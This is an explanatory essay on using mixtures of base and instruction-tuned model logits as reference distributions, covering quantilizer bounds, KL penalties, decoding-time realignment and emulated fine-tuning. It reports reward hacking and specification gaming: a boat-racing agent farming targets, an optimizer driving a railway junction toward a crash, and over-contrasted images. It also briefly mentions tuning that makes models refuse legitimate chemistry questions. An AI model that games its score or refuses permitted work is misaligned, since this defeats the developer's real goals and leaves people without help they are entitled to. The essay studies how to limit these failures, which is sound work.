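# Mixing the logits of base and instruction-tuned models to set a reference distribution

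## Reference distributions, coverage and harm

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Developers usually make one in two stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces a base model, which continues text of every kind, including unwanted kinds. Further training to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers produces a tuned model. The two models normally share a vocabulary, so a developer who has both can take a weighted average of their scores for each possible next word, with an adjustable weight λ on the tuned model. Pλ denotes the resulting mixture, so P0 is the base model and P1 is the tuned model.

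Such a mixture can serve as a reference distribution, the distribution over outputs that an optimizer starts from and stays close to. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for outputs with a high score. The scores are usually a little wrong, and staying close to the reference gives some protection against these errors. How much protection it gives can be calculated from probabilities.

### Tokens, logits and softmax

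Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe it as a linear combination of features that the network has learned. Logits can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

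p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)), with the sum running over all tokens j.

The program samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, therefore writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the preceding tokens.

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula shows that a token's log-probability equals its logit minus a constant that all the tokens share (Dymetman, 2026, *Exponential families from a single KL identity*). So adding two models' logits amounts to adding their log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling.

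For example, suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car, and the answer can only begin with one of three tokens, "Smash", "Call" or "Sorry".

| First token | Base logit | Base probability | Tuned logit | Tuned probability | Sum of logits | Probability from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smash | 2 | 0.665 | −4 | 0.002 | −2 | 0.006 |
| Call | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.730 | 3 | 0.876 |
| Sorry | 0 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.268 | 1 | 0.118 |

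Multiplying the two probabilities in each row gives 0.0012, 0.1786 and 0.0242. These add up to 0.204, the normalizer, usually written Z. Dividing each product by Z reproduces the last column, up to rounding. The probability of "Smash" falls from two thirds under the base model to less than one per cent, because multiplying by one very small probability makes the product very small.

### Optimizing a flawed score

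A developer who wants something better than a typical answer can search for outputs that score well on some measure. But the measure is only a proxy, so an output can score well without being what the developer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game by circling a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, even though it lost every race.

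Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of a system that controls two switches at a railway junction and so can leave the junction in four states. People value these states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The system gives the first three states the same scores as people do, but it gives the crash 1.0. One of their optimizers multiplies the starting probability of each state by exp(k × score) and rescales, where k is the strength of optimization. If all four states start out equally likely and k = 10, the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.96 while the average human value falls from 0.50 to 0.26, because the crash now has a probability of 70%.

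The outcome depends heavily on the starting distribution. Suppose the crash starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the other states share the rest evenly, and the same optimizer runs at the same strength on the same wrong score. The crash's probability then rises to only 0.7%, and average human value increases from 0.67 to 0.87. But at k = 100, the crash's probability is above 98% again. Cross and colleagues prove more generally that, in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states alike, a score that is wrong about a single state can be enough for unlimited optimization to end in the worst outcome. They take this as a reason to limit optimization pressure, and they name quantilizers as the design for doing so.

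### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization", a workshop paper in AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society*. Instead of returning the highest-scoring output, as a maximizer does, a quantilizer returns a random output from the best-scoring fraction q of a reference distribution. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), suggests using as the reference the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. This makes the quantilizer a compromise between imitating a person and maximizing.

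In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) describes a quantilizer that sorts all outputs by score and, starting from the top, keeps them until their combined probability under the reference P reaches q. If the last output would push the total past q, the quantilizer keeps only part of that output's probability. It sets the probability of everything else to zero and multiplies the kept probabilities by 1/q so that they sum to one. Setting q = 1 returns the reference unchanged, and as q shrinks towards zero, the quantilizer approaches a maximizer restricted to outputs the reference could produce.

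The bound follows in two lines. Write Q for the quantilizer's distribution. Every output either keeps its reference probability times 1/q, or loses some or all of it, so

Q(y) ≤ P(y) / q for every output y.

Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that output y does, which the score may ignore completely. Multiply both sides by c(y) and add up over all outputs:

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under P.

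The bound holds even if nobody knows c or which outputs are harmful. If q = 0.01 and the reference produces a harmful answer once in 100,000, the quantilizer produces one at most once in 1,000. It reaches that rate if every harmful answer scores in the top 1%, because harmful answers then make up (1/100,000) / (1/100) = 1/1,000 of that slice. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 100,000. The bound gives no protection at q = 0.01 if the reference produces a harmful answer once in 50, because it comes to 2 and no probability exceeds 1.

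Best-of-N, a common method that draws N answers from the reference distribution and keeps the best, has a similar limit. An answer can be kept only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it is at most N times its reference probability. So with 100 draws, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the reference distribution.

The guarantee depends on costs being non-negative. Suppose 99% of a reference's outputs carry a hidden benefit of 1 and the other 1% a hidden cost of 99. The average cost is zero, which looks harmless, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may select exactly the bad 1% and incur a cost of 99 every time. Carey's version of the guarantee allows hidden benefits up to a ceiling and loosens the bound to account for them. When hidden benefits and costs are both unlimited, only straight imitation of the reference keeps any guarantee. For a language model, this means counting harms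 separately, so that good answers don't cancel bad ones.

The LessWrong essay *when to use quantilization* presents Taylor's argument that, among all procedures guaranteed to multiply expected harm by at most 1/q, the quantilizer gets the highest expected score. All the harm could lie in the output whose probability a procedure raises by the largest factor, and expected harm would then rise by that same factor. Guaranteeing a cap therefore requires a density-ratio bound, a limit on how many times likelier any single output becomes. The quantilizer scores highest under this bound because it raises the probability of the best outputs by the full factor allowed. The essay also warns that picking the single output with the best sum of score and log-probability can multiply expected harm enormously, even though it looks cautious. This method puts all its probability on one output, which may be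 rare under the reference distribution.

There is less experimental evidence. Carey trained quantilizers, imitators and ordinary reward maximizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. The maximizers gamed the score in all three, and the quantilizers beat them on true performance. The quantilizers did clearly better than the imitators in one task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. Carey notes that these quantilizers had only samples from the reference distribution, not the distribution itself. Language models have an advantage here because they compute a probability for every token they might write.

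### The KL penalty

Most language-model training limits optimization in a softer way. It maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference:

expected score under Q − β × KL(Q ‖ P).

KL(Q ‖ P), the KL divergence, is the average under Q of the log ratio Q(y)/P(y). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of drifting. For a score s, the best possible Q is

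Qβ(y) = P(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(s/β) under P.

Dymetman's proof uses almost nothing except the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Substituting the formula for Qβ into KL(Q ‖ Qβ) and rearranging shows that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(Q ‖ Qβ). The first term doesn't depend on Q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only at Q = Qβ. Dymetman adds that physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, that control theorists had versions of it by 2007, and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The optimizer in the railway example is the same formula with k = 1/β.

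If scores lie between 0 and R, a density-ratio bound comes for free. The ratio Qβ(y)/P(y) is exp(s(y)/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(R/β), and Z is an average of numbers that are all at least 1, so

Qβ(y) ≤ exp(R/β) × P(y),

and expected cost rises by at most a factor of exp(R/β), by the same multiplication as before. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), where rewards run from 0 to 1 and η stands for 1/β, the factor would be exp(η).

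To match a quantilizer with q = 0.01, β has to be R divided by the natural logarithm of 100, or about 0.22R. The bound weakens quickly as β falls below that. At β = 0.1R the factor is about 22,000, so the bound allows a harm rate of one in 100,000 to rise to 22%. At β = 0.05R the factor is in the hundreds of millions, which is too large for the bound to be useful. The actual increase is often far smaller. In the railway case with a rare crash, where k = 10, the crash became about seven times likelier, because the other states already scored well and Z was large. A worst-case guarantee can't rely on this, because it depends on how the other states happen to score.

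This bound comes from the limited range of the scores and from reaching the exact optimum, not from the KL penalty itself. KL divergence averages the log ratio, so it can be small even when the ratio for one output is very large. Suppose an output's probability rises from one in a billion under the reference to 1%, and the other probabilities shrink slightly to make room. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, but that output has become ten million times more likely.

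### Coverage, harm and the choice of reference

A cap on density ratios also applies to good outputs. If useful answers have probability p under the reference, a quantilizer can raise that to at most p/q. With q = 0.01, useful answers can fill the whole top slice if they make up one part in 50 of the reference, but at most 2% of it if they make up one part in 5,000, even with a perfect score. So a reference needs coverage, which is the probability it gives to the good outputs an optimizer might need to find. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the expected number of samples before an optimal answer appears, averaged over prompts, so a smaller number means better coverage. Chen and colleagues measure how often an answer drawn from a target distribution is at least N times likelier under the target than under the model.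 They prove that Best-of-N succeeds with about N samples if and only if such answers are rare. Harm is the expected non-negative cost of an output drawn from the reference, the quantity that 1/q or exp(R/β) multiplies.

The base model is the natural choice for coverage. Chen and colleagues show that training to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage of the training data, and can do so even where the usual training loss looks poor. A base model keeps some probability on unusual proofs, odd styles and unpopular approaches because people wrote such things, but it also keeps some on abuse, fraud and dangerous instructions. If one in 1,000 of its answers is harmful (an invented figure), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may give harmful answers as often as once in ten.

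Using the tuned model as the reference reverses this. Its training makes harmful answers less likely, and each tenfold cut in the reference's harm rate lowers the ceiling tenfold. But the same training can also make good answers less likely. Huang and colleagues construct a worst case in which the base model needs at most six samples on average to find an optimal answer, and a standard reinforcement-learning method then drives the probability of that answer close to zero while the expected reward keeps rising. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this. On everyday requests, a tuned model may well cover good answers better than its base, which might respond to a question by listing more questions. The concern is about rare good answers, which an optimizer is meant to find.

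### Two ways to mix

A mixture is an attempt to get some of each. Adding logits with weights 1 − λ and λ produces a geometric mixture:

Pλ(y) = P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ / Z.

The alternative is an arithmetic mixture, (1 − λ) × P0(y) + λ × P1(y). A developer can sample from it by choosing one of the two models at random for each answer and having that model write the whole answer. The mixture needs no normalizer, because a weighted average of two probability distributions already sums to one.

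In the locked car example with λ = 0.5, the averaged logits are −1, 1.5 and 0.5, and the geometric mixture gives "Smash" a probability of 5.7%. The arithmetic mixture gives it 33%, which is half its probability under the base model plus almost nothing from the tuned one. An output needs support from both models to be likely under a geometric mixture, but from only one to be likely under an arithmetic mixture. The geometric mixture therefore lowers the probability of any output that only the base model favours, which is attractive when the output is harmful but much less so when it is a rare good answer that tuning has suppressed.

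Any method that mixes logits therefore raises two questions. The first is whether λ trades coverage against harm in a principled way when the mixture serves as the reference for limited optimization, or only shifts probability between two models and leaves the developer to measure the effect. The second is whether the mixture that people actually sample from has a probability density that a bound on expected cost can use. Both bounds compare the optimized system with P(y), the probability of a complete output under the reference, but a program that mixes logits rescales at every token, which in general gives a different distribution from rescaling once over all possible outputs.

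## Decoding-time realignment: one pair of models and one weight

The strength β of the penalty for drifting from the reference is hard to choose in advance. If β is too high, training changes the model very little, and if it is too low, the model learns to exploit errors in the reward. Developers therefore tend to train several models with different values of β and compare them, which takes a lot of compute. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that mixing the logits of one trained model with those of the model it started from approximates what training with another β would have produced. This method, called DeRa, gives the mixing weight λ an exact meaning under an assumption that real training meets only roughly.

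### Every penalty strength from two models

Let P0 be the model before training with a reward r, and P1 the model after training with penalty strength β. If training reached the best possible result, the formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives

P1(y) = P0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z1.

Rearranging this expresses the reward through the two models:

exp(r(y)/β) = Z1 × P1(y) / P0(y).

Now suppose the developer had used strength β/λ instead. The optimum would have been proportional to P0(y) × exp(λr(y)/β). The exponential here is exp(r(y)/β) raised to the power λ, so it equals Z1^λ × (P1(y)/P0(y))^λ. The factor Z1^λ is the same for every answer and disappears on rescaling, which leaves

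P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ / Z.

This is the geometric mixture Pλ. The optimal models for all penalty strengths are therefore mixtures of the same two models, and they can be computed without knowing the reward. Setting λ = 0 corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty, λ = 0.5 doubles the penalty, and λ = 2 halves it. Values above 1 extrapolate further in the direction that training took.

In the railway example, the crash had a probability of 70% at optimization strength k = 10. Because the four states started out equally likely, setting λ = 2 squares the probabilities at k = 10 and rescales them. This raises the probability of the crash to 88%, exactly what the optimizer produces at k = 20, and we don't need the scores to calculate it.

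### When training falls short of the optimum

The derivation requires P1 to be the exact optimum. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how far real training falls short of it. They compared the rewards from three common methods with the highest reward that any method could reach at the same KL divergence. The methods were PPO and GRPO, which are reinforcement-learning algorithms, and DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. All three stayed well below the limit at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings, both on a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model and on a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N came close to the limit, but at the largest divergence it needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt.

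Part of the theorem survives this. For any two models, define

s(y) = log(P1(y) / P0(y)).

This is the implicit reward of tuning, high for answers that training made more likely and low for those it made less likely. Since P0(y) × exp(s(y)) is P1(y), the tuned model is exactly optimal for s with a penalty strength of 1. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) credits this observation to the inventors of DPO. More generally, Pλ is the exact optimum for s at strength 1/λ. But s may not match the reward the developer had in mind, and λ multiplies any mismatch. If imperfect training left an answer's log ratio too high by 1, λ = 2 makes its log weight in the mixture too high by 2.

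### The sampling rule

Computing Pλ exactly would require a sum over all possible answers. DeRa mixes at each token instead, which is an approximation because it rescales every time. Both models read the prompt and the text so far, and the program samples the next token from

softmax(λ × tuned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits).

In the locked car example, λ = 2 means doubling the tuned logits and subtracting the base logits, which gives −10 for "Smash", 3 for "Call" and 2 for "Sorry". The probability of "Smash" falls from about 1 in 550 under the tuned model to about 1 in 600,000, while the probabilities of the other two hardly change.

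Generating text with two models takes twice the time and memory. Liu and colleagues suggest using DeRa to find a promising strength and then retraining once at that strength. Averaging the two models' parameters avoids the extra time and memory, but it scored worse in their test. Zhu and colleagues instead train a single model to imitate the mixture.

### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues first tried DeRa on a task where they knew the reward exactly. They gave a small summarization model a reward of 0 for any summary between 40 and 50 units long and −1 for anything else. They trained it once at β = 0.1, mixed it with its starting model at various weights λ, and trained separate models at the matching values of β. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of lengths. But the quality of the summaries, as judged by Google's PaLM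 2, fell in both groups as λ rose. Length is a poor proxy for quality, since a copy of the article cut off at the right point earns full reward.

The second test used Reddit posts and a reward model trained on human preferences between summaries. Starting again from β = 0.1, the researchers tried weights λ of 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, equivalent to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. They generated summaries of 1,000 posts and had PaLM 2 choose the better of each pair. Some mixtures with λ above 1 beat the original tuned model, and so did models retrained at those strengths. When the researchers repeated the test with DPO, the DeRa results favoured a stronger penalty instead.

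Extrapolation did less well on another measure, which counts how often a model gives a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. DeRa and the retrained models scored similarly at low λ but diverged as λ grew. Having a judge compare finished summaries can miss such differences, which matter for any bound that depends on the probabilities themselves.

The appendix covers a general chat model, Zephyr-7B, which its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, on a scale from 1 to 10. The score was near its best at λ = 1 and slightly lower at 0.5. A model retrained at the strength corresponding to λ = 0.5 scored 7.23, against 7.37 for the original, and kept more of its skill at mathematics.

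### Beyond λ = 1

Very high weights damaged the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, Zephyr gave instructions at λ = 0, a warning at λ = 1, and a warning with words run together at λ = 10. In another test, PaLM 2 had to turn lists of arguments into prose without adding anything. It invented material at very low λ and kept to the arguments at λ = 2, but at λ = 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters.

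A likely reason is that the exponent on P0 is negative above λ = 1, so the mixture divides by the reference's probability. Suppose both models give an ordinary token a probability of 1/2, and a nonsense token has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model and one in a million under the tuned model. At λ = 2, the nonsense token's weight before rescaling is 1/1,000, against 1/2 for the ordinary token. At λ = 5, its weight is a million and the ordinary token's is still 1/2, so the mixture almost always picks the nonsense token even though both models give it a tiny probability.

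Moderate extrapolation has had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues compared DeRa at λ = 2 with the DPO model for four pairs of models. The benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, measure how often a judge model prefers a system's answers to those of a fixed baseline model. The AlpacaEval figures correct for answer length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, DeRa | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, DeRa |
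|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |

The two larger models improved on both benchmarks. The results for the smaller ones are harder to trust because their AlpacaEval scores under DeRa match to two decimal places, both with and without the length correction. At least one of those entries may be a copying error.

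Extrapolation has also worked for reasoning models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found that the log-probabilities of most tokens change almost linearly during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If so, extending the line through two checkpoints should predict a later one. This is the DeRa formula with λ above 1 and an early checkpoint as P0. On three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, the extrapolated logits scored 0.467 on average, compared with 0.448 for continued training. Because these scores measure correctness, they are less likely to be a flawed proxy than a judge's preferences. None of these benchmarks measured how often the mixtures gave harmful answers.

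### A raw base model as the reference

DeRa usually pairs a supervised fine-tuned model, which has learned from example answers, with the same model after training with a reward. Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained model can also serve as the reference, and suggest the published base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as pairs. The algebra is the same for these pairs, but λ has a different meaning.

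Write S for the supervised fine-tuned model that comes between the base model and the finished one. The implicit reward then has two parts:

log(P1/P0) = log(S/P0) + log(P1/S).

The first part reflects learning to answer questions in the right format and at a sensible length. The second reflects the later training with a reward. Only the second part came from a KL-penalized objective with a known β, so λ no longer corresponds to a penalty strength β/λ for that reward. A weight of 0.5 halves both parts, so someone who wants a less cautious assistant may get one that is also less inclined to answer the question. To weaken only the later training, one has to mix P1 with S.

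The reason to use a raw base model anyway is its coverage of unusual answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proposition that mixing logits with a weight between 0 and 1 can't recover answers that both models make very unlikely. In the sequence-level mixture, P0(y)^(1−λ) × P1(y)^λ is never larger than the larger of the two probabilities, so Pλ(y) is at most that probability divided by Z. If both models give an answer a probability of one in a million and Z is 0.5, the mixture gives it at most two in a million. When supervised fine-tuning has already suppressed an unusual but good answer, mixing S with P1 won't bring it back, but mixing in the base model might.

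The experiments on summaries and on Zephyr used supervised fine-tuned references, so they are weak evidence about mixing a base model with an instruction-tuned one. Those two models usually differ much more than a fine-tuned reference and its aligned version do. There may also be no retrained model to compare the mixture with, because no single β describes how the instruction-tuned model was trained.

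### The extension to image models

*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step the model draws a slightly cleaner version of the image from a Gaussian distribution. A geometric mixture of two Gaussians is also a Gaussian for λ between 0 and 1, so every step has an exact formula. If the two models have means μ0 and μ1 and the same variance, the mixture keeps that variance and has mean (1 − λ)μ0 + λμ1. The method as a whole is still approximate because it mixes the models one step at a time, as the language-model version does one token at a time.

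The researchers trained the image generator SDXL at six penalty strengths and used each version to imitate the others on 500 prompts. For weights between 0 and 1, the average error was below 0.5% on three automatic measures of image quality. This percentage overstates the accuracy, because the retrained models hardly differ from one another. Their average scores on one measure, PickScore, range only from 0.2273 to 0.2314, a spread of about 1.8%. It is fairer to compare the error with the standard deviation between models. The typical PickScore error was about a fifth of that, which is still good.

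The results were worse beyond λ = 1. When the researchers used a model trained at β = 2,000 to imitate one trained at β = 500, which requires λ = 4, the PickScore was off by 1.3%, which is most of the spread between the models. They warn that extrapolation can produce an invalid variance. An invalid variance can't be the cause when the two models share a variance, as they do in the paper's main theorem, because the mixture then has the same variance at every λ.

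DeRaDiff also partly reversed reward hacking. A model trained at β = 250 produced garish, over-contrasted images. Mixing it with its reference at λ = 0.125 imitates training at β = 2,000, which led to less reward hacking. On a standard measure, this reduced the distance between its images and those of a model actually trained at β = 2,000 from 73 to 51. For a mildly affected model, trained at β = 750, the distance fell only from 50 to 48.

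### What raising λ does to harm

These experiments support adjusting λ as a substitute for retraining at another penalty strength. A direct calculation helps to settle the separate question of whether λ is a principled way to control the tradeoff between coverage and harm. The calculation applies to the sequence-level mixture, which the token-by-token sampler only approximates.

In terms of the implicit reward, Pλ(y) = P0(y) × exp(λs(y)) / Z. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to λ gives

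d log Pλ(y) / dλ = s(y) − Eλ[s],

where Eλ is the average under Pλ. The second term appears because the derivative of log Z is the average of s. Multiplying both sides by c(y) × Pλ(y), where c(y) is again the harm of answer y, and adding up over all answers gives

d Eλ[c] / dλ = Eλ[c × s] − Eλ[c] × Eλ[s] = Covλ(c, s).

The covariance is positive if harm and implicit reward tend to be high together, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same identity for any distribution reweighted by the exponential of a score.

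Replacing c with s turns the covariance into a variance, which is never negative, so raising λ never lowers the average implicit reward. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) includes a proof that the KL divergence from the reference grows with λ at a rate of λ times this variance, so raising a positive λ never moves the mixture back towards P0. No distribution equally close to P0 in KL divergence has a higher average implicit reward than Pλ. This makes λ a principled way to control the trade-off between closeness to P0 and implicit reward, but neither of these measures harm.

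If each answer is either harmful or harmless and the harm rate is h, the covariance equals

h(1 − h) × (average s of harmful answers − average s of harmless answers).

So harm falls as λ rises only where tuning favoured harmless answers over harmful ones on average, with the averages taken under the current mixture. These averages shift as λ changes, and the sign can shift with them. Suppose tuning nearly eliminates crude abuse but makes flattering falsehoods ten times likelier (the figures are invented):

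| λ | Crude abuse | Flattering falsehoods | Total harm | Good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 20.1% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |

Total harm is lowest near λ = 1 and then rises steeply, although the average implicit reward rises throughout. If we count only falsehoods as harm, harm increases at every step, including between λ = 0 and λ = 1.

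Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that, when a proxy is optimized more and more strongly, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This requires the true reward itself to change direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but they state the theorem for any bounded true reward. Where the theorem holds, a developer could search for the best λ by stopping at the first change of direction.

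Four answers are enough to show the problem. Suppose their probabilities under P0 are in the ratio 1 : 1/10 : 1/1,000 : 1/1,000,000, tuning multiplies these weights by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the first and third answers are harmful. The harm rate is 91% at λ = 0, 39% at 1.5, 61% at 2.5 and 9% at 4. A developer who stopped at the first minimum would miss the much lower rate at larger λ.

The same formula applies to coverage. If c is 1 for useful answers and 0 for others, raising λ makes useful answers more likely wherever c and the implicit reward have a positive covariance. If tuning favoured useful answers and disfavoured harmful ones, raising λ makes useful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely, at least for a while. A trade-off arises if tuning disfavoured both, for instance by teaching the model to refuse legitimate chemistry questions as well as dangerous ones. The covariance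 can also differ between prompts, so the same value of λ may reduce harm on some requests and increase it on others.

A developer can estimate these effects before using the mixture. A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues implies that the total change in expected harm between 0 and λ is the covariance, under P0, of c and (P1/P0)^λ / Z. The developer only has to sample answers from P0, label the harmful ones and compute each answer's probability under both models. In the researchers' experiments, similar estimates of reward usually stabilized within 1,000 samples per prompt, though more slowly at weak penalties (high λ). Estimating rare harms takes far more samples. If P0 gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 samples, a batch of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one.

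## Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning: applying a small model's tuning to a large one

A developer can mix a model with its own tuned version only if someone has tuned it. Tuning can cost too much for the largest models, and outsiders can't do it at all when the owner keeps the model's parameters private. But small models often come in both a base and a tuned version, and the difference between their logits records what tuning changed. Several methods add this difference to the logits of a large base model:

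large base logits + α × (small tuned logits − small base logits).

Write p0 and p1, in lower case, for the small base and small tuned models, and keep P0 for the large base model. The corresponding distribution over whole answers is

Gα(y) = P0(y) × (p1(y) / p0(y))^α / Z.

At α = 0, this is the large base model. If the small and large pairs are the same models, it is the geometric mixture Pλ with λ = α.

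In the locked car example, tuning changed the logits by −6 for "Smash" and by +1 for both "Call" and "Sorry". Suppose a larger base model has logits of 3, 2 and −1, so that it starts with "Smash" 72% of the time. Adding these changes gives −3, 3 and 0, and the probability of "Smash" falls to 0.2%. Adding half of each change (α = 0.5) reduces it to 7%.

### Experts and anti-experts

In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula to make generated text less toxic. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and another copy, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added twice the difference (α = 2) to the logits of GPT-2 Large. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts,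 they generated 25 short continuations. According to an automatic classifier, GPT-2 alone produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, and the combination did so for 13%.

Most of this reduction depended on the anti-expert. The expert on its own still produced a toxic continuation for 46% of the prompts. Replacing the expert with the base model while keeping the anti-expert gave a rate of 19%, but made the text much less fluent. The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. Raters judged the combination less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse, though they compared randomly chosen continuations rather than the worst of 25.

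The expert and anti-expert could be much smaller than the model they steered, which made the method attractive for large models. The smallest versions reduced the rate to 12%.

The formula also works in the opposite direction. The same researchers trained a pair of models on positive and negative film reviews and steered GPT-2 with α = 3.2 or α = −3.2. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively 99% of the time, α = −3.2 cut that share to 36%. They warn that someone could use the method to generate hateful text.

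### A reward for every pair of models

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used a small tuned model as the expert and its own base model as the anti-expert. They called the method emulated fine-tuning. Their justification rests on the implicit reward, log(P1/P0), for which any tuned model P1 is exactly optimal. This identity proves little. For any distribution Q,

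average of log(P1/P0) under Q − KL(Q ‖ P0) = −KL(Q ‖ P1),

because the log P0 terms on the left cancel. Maximizing the implicit reward with a KL penalty is therefore just another description of imitating P1.

The identity holds for every pair of models, so no experiment could contradict it. It holds for a model trained to write insults, whose implicit reward is high for insults, and for a model ruined by a programming error during training. It therefore doesn't show that the reward is good or that the training used a KL penalty.

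It also doesn't recover the original penalty strength, since doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimum unchanged. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt also changes nothing, so implicit rewards can rank answers to one prompt but can't be compared across prompts. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) states that tuned models and rewards correspond one to one if the average reward under the base model is fixed at 1. This must be a slip, because the average of log(P1/P0) under P0 is −KL(P0 ‖ P1), which is never positive. The exponential of the reward averages to 1.

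The identity lets us change the base model. If we take log(p1/p0) as the reward and penalize distance from the large base model P0, the usual formula for the optimum gives G1. More generally, Gα is the optimum at penalty strength 1/α. *Logit Grafting*, an ICML 2026 paper, includes the same result and concludes that α has a clear meaning as a strength. This is true, but α measures how much weight the mixture gives the small pair's implicit reward, whatever that reward favours.

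Emulation is a stronger claim, namely that G1 approximates what tuning the large model would have produced. To see when this would be exact, let P1 be the tuned version of the large model, s = log(P1/P0) its implicit reward, and t = log(p1/p0) the implicit reward of the small pair. Then

G1(y) = P1(y) × exp(t(y) − s(y)) / Z.

The two distributions are equal only if t − s is the same for every answer. This would happen if both models had trained on the same reward r with the same β and reached the exact optimum, since s and t would then each equal r/β minus a constant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that real training falls well short of the optimum, and it may fall short in different ways for models of different sizes. If the small model's tuning raised one answer's probability relative to the others by a factor a thousand times larger than the large model's tuning would have, G1 makes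 that answer a thousand times too likely relative to the others.

### Large-scale pretraining with small-scale tuning

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Falcon model families, using Vicuna as the chat version of Llama-1. The small models had 7 billion parameters and the largest had 180 billion. They used 256 prompts from a set of everyday chatbot requests and 256 from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. GPT-4 counted the factual errors in each answer and estimated how likely a critical user was to be satisfied with it.

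Adding the small model's tuning difference to the large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned model. Adding a large model's tuning difference to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness. The researchers take this as evidence that larger-scale pretraining mainly adds factual knowledge, while larger-scale tuning mainly makes answers more helpful.

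The factual scores depend on GPT-4's judgement, which the researchers checked against paid annotators' judgements on 100 answers. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed only 61% of the time about whether an answer contained any error. The researchers examined 30 of the disagreements closely and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. If that rate holds for all the disagreements, GPT-4 was wrong about at least 9% of the answers.

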